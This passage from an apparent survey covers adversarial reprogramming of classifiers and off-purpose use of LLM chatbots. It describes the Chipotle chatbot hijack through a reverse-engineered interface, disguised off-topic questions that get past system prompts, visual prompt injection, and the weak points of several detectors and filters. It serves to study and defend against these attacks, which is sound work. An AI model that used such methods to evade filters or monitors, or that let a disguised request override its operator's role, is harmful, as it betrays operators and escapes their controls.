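Some black-box methods also avoid sending near-copies. Zhang and colleagues' one-pass method sends each training image to the service only once. With GPT-4o as the service, it reached 87.2% accuracy on satellite images for about 30 cents. On an open model, the same task took 160 queries, which could trigger at most three bans from the 50-neighbour detector.

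A service might still be able to detect a finished adversarial program, because the program puts the same frame around every input. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a service could recognise reprogrammed inputs, either from this repetition or because they look so unlike ordinary photographs. Zheng and colleagues note that judging queries one at a time has worked poorly against adversarial examples. That finding may not apply to adversarial programs, which don't have to be subtle in the way adversarial examples usually are.

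Lee and colleagues define the similarity of two pictures x and y in a way that would suit this case:

D(x, y) = min d(x′, y′)

Here x′ and y′ are small windows from anywhere in the two pictures, and d is the distance between the windows. Two inputs with the same frame have at least one identical window, so D is zero however different their centres are. Blacklight approximates this measure with its codes, so it might well flag an adversarial program in use.

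Reprogrammed inputs have a fixed frame around a changing centre, so they closely resemble stills from a fixed camera, which share a background. Blacklight flagged nearly all of those stills. The newer detector cleared them because their scores didn't depend on one another, and it would probably clear queries that use a finished program for the same reason. A provider might therefore have to choose between flagging security camera images and missing reprogrammed inputs.

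Tracking how much each pixel varies across an account's queries is a simpler check that might help tell the two apart. Camera stills contain some sensor noise and changes in light, whereas the pixels in a digital frame would be exactly the same each time. Keeping a running average and variance for every pixel would take about 1.2 megabytes per account for 224-by-224-pixel pictures, however many queries the customer sent. Borders, logos and black bars would cause false alarms, and the check would miss a pattern laid over the whole picture because no pixel would stay constant.

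Hiding the program from people could make it easier for a stateful detector to find. The hidden version from 2018 uses the same ImageNet photograph for every input, so an account using it would send almost the same picture repeatedly.

The provider could also count which classes the model returns for each account, which would take very little memory. If an attacker assigns six ImageNet classes to each of five eye-disease classes, a working program would mostly produce answers from the same 30 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But a customer who submits only dog photos would also get a narrow range of answers, and the check would work less well against attackers who use the full list of scores.

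All of these checks for finished programs are inferences from how the attack works. A basic test would only need to run a detector on a set of reprogrammed inputs and a set of ordinary customers' pictures, including camera stills and medical images, and count how many of each it flags.

### Advice to providers

Isaac and Reno, engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson, recommend protecting access to the model and its weights, updating the model regularly, and monitoring it for unusual behaviour while it runs. Their advice is not an official standard, and they don't say what to monitor or what should count as unusual. Monitoring the model's accuracy for other customers wouldn't reveal reprogramming, because the attack doesn't change the weights.

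Keeping the weights private protects a model better than monitoring alone, because it forces the attacker to query the service or rely on a surrogate. But Isaac and Reno warn, in their section on stealing models through queries, that a service built on a public model can remain exposed even if the provider restricts access. An attacker can study the public original indefinitely. This weakness probably extends to reprogramming, because a program learned on the original could be a good starting point for reprogramming the service's version.

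They also suggest limiting how fast customers can send queries, again as a defence against model stealing. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the larger skin-lesion attack from scratch would take 52 days on one account, if nothing else stopped it. The smallest attack from a surrogate would take five days.

They recommend logging queries with the version of the model that answered them, keeping sensitive data out of the logs, and restricting who can read them. A detector that stores 256 numbers instead of a picture helps keep sensitive data out, but those numbers still carry information about what the customer sent.

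## Do these findings apply to language and vision-language models?

Adversarial programs work on text classifiers too, but someone who wants a company's chatbot to do a different job can often just ask it. Adversarial training of language models probably does little to prevent this, because it mostly teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and off-topic requests can be harmless. System prompts and off-topic filters address the problem more directly. In tests, they stop most questions that are plainly off-topic, but models that rely on a system prompt alone answer most of the same questions when they are disguised.

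### Programs for text

An attacker can add a pattern to an image because pixels are numbers. Text consists of separate words or characters, so Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, learned a table of substitutions instead. It replaces each token (here a word or a character) of the attacker's text with a token from the target model's vocabulary, depending on the tokens around it. For position i in the text t, the program computes

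hᵢ = Σⱼ θ[j, t₍ᵢ₊⌊ₖ/₂⌋₋ⱼ₎], with j running from 0 to k − 1

πᵢ = softmax(hᵢ)

θ is the adversarial program, an array of learned scores. k is the number of neighbouring tokens that count, and πᵢ gives a probability for every possible replacement. The main experiments used a k of 5. With a k of 1, the program ignores the neighbours, and accuracy was much lower.

Gradients can't pass through a choice between whole words, so for their white-box attack, Neekhara and colleagues gave the classifier a weighted blend of words during training and gradually sharpened the blend into a single word. Their black-box attacker knows the model's vocabulary but sees only the label it returns. The attacker tries random substitutions, counts +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and makes the successful substitutions more likely.

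In one experiment, a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need was reprogrammed to sort surnames by language. The program turned "Murphy" into "world live exp city What university All is off". The network classified this as a question about a location, the class that stood for Scottish names.

The attacks covered three kinds of network in 15 combinations of network, original task and new task. The table gives the range of accuracies for each new task. The last column is for a one-layer network about as simple as the adversarial program, which an attacker could train without reprogramming someone else's network.

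| New task | Trained for the task | White-box attack | Black-box attack | One-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 99.8–99.9% | 97.0–99.7% | 81.0–93.5% | 71.5% |
| Questions, 6 types | 96.7–98.3% | 95.2–97.6% | 68.6–95.0% | 83.8% |
| Arabic tweets, 2 sentiments | 87.3–88.8% | 83.5–88.3% | 73.5–84.0% | 74.8% |

The white-box attacks performed nearly as well as networks trained for the task, and all of them beat the one-layer network. Three of the 15 black-box attacks did worse than the one-layer network, so in those cases the attacker would have gained nothing from using the target model.

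Untrained networks gave mixed results, as they did with images. White-box accuracy on untrained LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, ranged from 28% to 52%. But an untrained convolutional network reached 84.3% on the Arabic tweets, compared with 87.0% for the same design trained on film reviews.

None of these networks had a defence. The work on image classifiers suggests returning only the top label, which would block an attacker who needs the full list of scores. But Neekhara and colleagues' black-box attack used no scores and reached up to 95.0% accuracy.

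Later work extended learned programs to much larger models. For example, Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for Google's T5 in 2021. A soft prompt consists of numbers that replace the model's internal representation of words, so nobody can type one into a chat window. An attacker would need a copy of the model or a service that accepts such input.

### When asking is enough

Many company chatbots run on general-purpose models. Amazon, for example, says its shopping assistant Rufus uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model. A company usually limits such a model with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. The model keeps its other abilities, and a customer's message may bring them out. According to Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, the earliest prompt injection attack did this by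 overriding the developer's instructions to give an application a new purpose.

In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the chatbot that customers of the restaurant chain Chipotle can use to order food, would also answer complex coding questions and write Python. Wright (2026) reports in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* that Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat function communicates with the company's servers and built an interface that let other software use the bot for free. Rob Dezendorf then connected the bot to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max.

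Chipotle soon changed its product to block this route. Wright doesn't report whether Pepper still writes code for people who use the official chat window. So the theft of computation that Elsayed and colleagues described as a hypothetical risk in 2018 has now happened, without anyone having to train an adversarial program.

The harm to Chipotle seems to have been small. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Wright that the activity didn't meaningfully affect the company's costs. The lawyers Wright interviewed thought a hacking charge was highly unlikely, since the bot is free and open to the public. A claim for breach of the terms of use was more plausible. Lev-Aritz saw the main legal risk in Dezendorf's step-by-step guide, which invited others to do the same with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia.

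Off-purpose answers can cause trouble even when they use almost no computation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only explain how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a correct answer could break regulations or professional rules.

### How well a system prompt holds

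Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether models stay within a role that a system prompt gives them. They wrote 21 such prompts. Each one lists what the assistant should and shouldn't do, adds rules against manipulation, and shows examples of good answers and refusals. They then asked three kinds of question:

- 50 questions for each role that the assistant should answer
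- 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, which it should refuse
- the same exam questions, after another language model had rewritten them to look relevant to the role

The table shows results in English for six of the 20 open-weight models. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Answers relevant questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
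|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral (24) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Mistral resisted the disguise best, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Qwen-3 handled plain questions almost perfectly but answered over 70% of the disguised ones. The paper reports that the disguise raised failures from 12.24% to 70.72%, apparently on average across Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. However, its table shows that these three models failed on 83% of disguised questions, and that refusals fell by 70.72 percentage points.

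Lei and colleagues also tested fixes that take little compute. Adding text that points the model back to its system prompt improved results by up to 41% for Llama-3.3 and 27% for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Adding text that points it back to the user's question improved results by up to 23%. Steering the models' internal activity helped little. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

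The disguise somewhat resembles an adversarial program because the attacker applies one fixed procedure to every question, but the procedure needs no gradients or training. It needs a call to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for each question, so an attacker would have little reason to use it to steal computation from a smaller model when they could ask the Llama model directly. It makes more sense when the target is much stronger than the Llama model, or when the attacker can write a disguise by hand.

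Exam questions are also an imperfect proxy for real misuse, because each is short and self-contained. Someone who wants a free coding assistant has to keep it working through a long series of requests.

### What adversarial training protects

In 2025, *MixAT* compared adversarial training methods that train on attack strings found by search, perturbed word representations or rephrased requests. All of them aim to make a model keep refusing harmful requests under attack. In 2026, He and colleagues hardened text classifiers so that they would keep giving the right label when someone alters the text.

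Asking a restaurant's chatbot for a Python script is neither a harmful request nor an attempt to change a label. *MixAT* counts refusals of harmless requests against a model, so a model that does well on both measures will write the script unless something else stops it. This is an inference, since neither score measures whether a model stays within an assigned role.

Hardening a model might incidentally discourage off-purpose use. MixAT made Zephyr-7B refuse more harmless requests, and some of those could be off-purpose, but the model would also refuse more requests from ordinary customers.

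A provider could instead adapt the training to teach the model to refuse off-topic questions, plain or disguised, while still answering relevant ones. Each example would pair a question with a system prompt, so one round of training could in principle serve many roles. The results for Mistral suggest that the provider would need to watch for refusals of legitimate questions.

### Off-topic filters

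Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built a filter that checks a user's message before the main model answers it. The filter takes the system prompt and the message as input and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic for that prompt. Because the system prompt is part of the input, a company does not have to retrain the filter to use it for a new chatbot.

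A chatbot has no customer messages before it launches, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages. They used about 17,000 pairs for most of their work. The table compares how some of the methods they tried performed on held-out pairs. Recall is the share of off-topic messages that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are off-topic.

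| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained filter, reading both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| Trained filter, reading each text separately | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini asked to label each message | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic questions | 94% | 97% |
| Similarity between the two texts, no training | 97% | 42% |

Each trained filter processes about 2,000 pairs a minute on an Nvidia T4, a modest graphics processor, and so adds about 0.03 seconds to each message.

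These precision figures would be much lower in most real services. Half of the generated messages were off-topic, so with 99% precision and recall, the filter wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary messages. If, for illustration, only one message in 1,000 were off-topic, then out of 100,000 messages the filter would catch 99 of the 100 off-topic ones and block about 1,000 ordinary ones.

The messages also came from a language model, not from people trying to get past a filter. When Chua and colleagues tried prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on language models, recall fell to 68% for the filter that reads both texts together and 82% for the other filter. The disguised questions from *OffTopicEval* would be a more direct test.

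*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a filter in a working system that answers questions from scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A short call to a language model labels each message before the system searches its documents. The filter accepts general greetings and questions about structural biology, and rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam. This also avoids wasting computation on irrelevant messages.

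A filter like this might have blocked requests for Pepper to write code, but only if it ran on Chipotle's servers. Soltan's interface bypassed the chat window, so it would also have bypassed any check built into the web page.

### Detecting a change of task from inside the model

Abdelnabi and colleagues looked for signs of a new task in the model's activations, the numbers that it computes while it reads. They were concerned with assistants that read outside material, such as a web page or an email, in which someone has hidden an instruction. Their detector works in three steps:

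1. Record the activations at the last token after the model has read the user's request.
2. Record them again after it has also read the outside text.
3. Subtract the first set from the second, and let a simple linear classifier judge the difference.

The model's activations shift in a recognisable way when the outside text contains an instruction, whereas text that contains only information should leave the model's task unchanged. On six language models, the detector reached a ROC AUC above 0.99 on attacks and topics absent from its training data, which means that a random text with a hidden instruction scored higher than a random clean text more than 99% of the time. The AUC alone doesn't show how many clean texts the detector would flag, because that depends on the threshold the operator sets.

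The detector also leaves the language model unchanged, but it treats the user's request as trusted. In off-purpose use, the request is the problem. If someone asks Pepper for a Python script, the first recording already contains the new task.

An operator could try instead to compare activations recorded after the system prompt with those recorded after the user's message. But nearly every message to an assistant contains some instruction, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found that their detector responds to instructions whether or not they are malicious. It might therefore flag a burrito order as well as the request for a Python script. The detector would have to learn which changes of task the system prompt allows, which is close to what Chua and colleagues' filter does using only text.

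### Attacks hidden in images

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, so attackers can again use the small pixel changes of ordinary adversarial examples. In visual prompt injection, an attacker alters a picture so that the model gives the attacker's chosen output, such as an advertisement, a phishing link or a command to delete emails. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that checks whether an answer depends on something abnormal in the picture.

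AVERT first lets the model answer as usual. It then compares the model's internal activity with averages from clean pictures, and finds the directions in which this picture deviates most. Two tests follow:

s_LC = average of [ℓₜ(q) − ℓₜ^⊥(q)]

s_QI = average of [ℓₜ(q′) − ℓₜ(q)]

ℓₜ(q) is the log-probability of the answer's t-th token given the user's question q, and ℓₜ^⊥(q) is the same after AVERT has removed the abnormal directions. The first test averages over the three tokens whose probability drops the most. A large value means that the answer collapses without the abnormal part of the picture. The second test replaces q with unrelated questions q′, such as "What is 17 plus 25?", and averages over the first four tokens. A high value means that the model would give nearly the same answer whatever the user asked. If either test exceeds its threshold, the model answers again without the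 abnormal directions.

AVERT cut the average success rate of white-box attacks on four models from 86–90% to at most 0.6%. The attackers knew the model but not the defence. The models kept at least 96% of their performance on 13 ordinary benchmarks. AVERT flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers on the data that Nguyen and colleagues used to develop it. A false alarm does less damage than in an off-topic filter because the user still gets an answer, though the model may have lost some detail from the picture.

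The two tests might respond differently to a learned program. For example, Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained a frame on MiniGPT-4 that made the model better at reading house numbers. If the improved answers depend on abnormal activity that the frame causes, the first test could flag them. The second probably wouldn't, because those answers still depend on the question. Nguyen and colleagues' attacks all force a chosen output, so their results don't show how the tests would respond to a program like this one.

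AVERT offers less protection against someone who types an off-purpose question about a normal photograph, since nothing in the picture is abnormal. A user could also get past a filter that reads only typed text by photographing a handwritten question, and AVERT may not detect anything abnormal in that picture either.

Another defence is to adversarially train the image encoder, as with AdvXL-G, which kept most of its captioning score under small pixel changes. Nguyen and colleagues note that this protects only the encoder that was trained. It also does not protect against requests made in text.

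### Which image-classifier results carry over

Studies of text classifiers, T5 and MiniGPT-4 provide direct evidence that someone can give a frozen model a new task through its inputs alone. Evidence from T5 also indicates that learned prompts can become much less effective on another model.

Results from image classifiers show only by analogy how adversarial training might affect learned programs in language and vision-language models. Robust image models lost much of their reprogramming accuracy when the attacker had to use a simple label mapping, but recovered most of it with a trained output layer. A chatbot needs no label mapping, because the user can ask for the answer in any form. If the analogy holds, adversarial training would protect a chatbot less than it protects an image classifier that returns a single label.

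The argument about defensive distillation should hold at least partly for language models. They also use softmax and cross-entropy to predict each token, so an attacker with the weights would still get strong gradients from a distilled model. An attacker who uses only labels, like the one in Neekhara and colleagues' black-box experiments, wouldn't be affected by saturated scores, because changing the softmax temperature never changes which label scores highest.

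Several findings don't apply to plain-language requests. A perturbation budget has no meaning when users may write anything. A model update can break a learned program, but the same English sentence may work just as well on the new version. Stateful detection relies on spotting the thousands of near-identical queries an attacker sends while learning a program, and someone who just asks for code doesn't send them.

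Plain requests to a chatbot are easier to police in one respect, because the operator can read them. An operator who sees a request for Python code knows what the attacker wants, but can't tell that from a digit inside a garish frame. Off-topic filters can therefore work on chatbots, and the natural way around them is to disguise the request.
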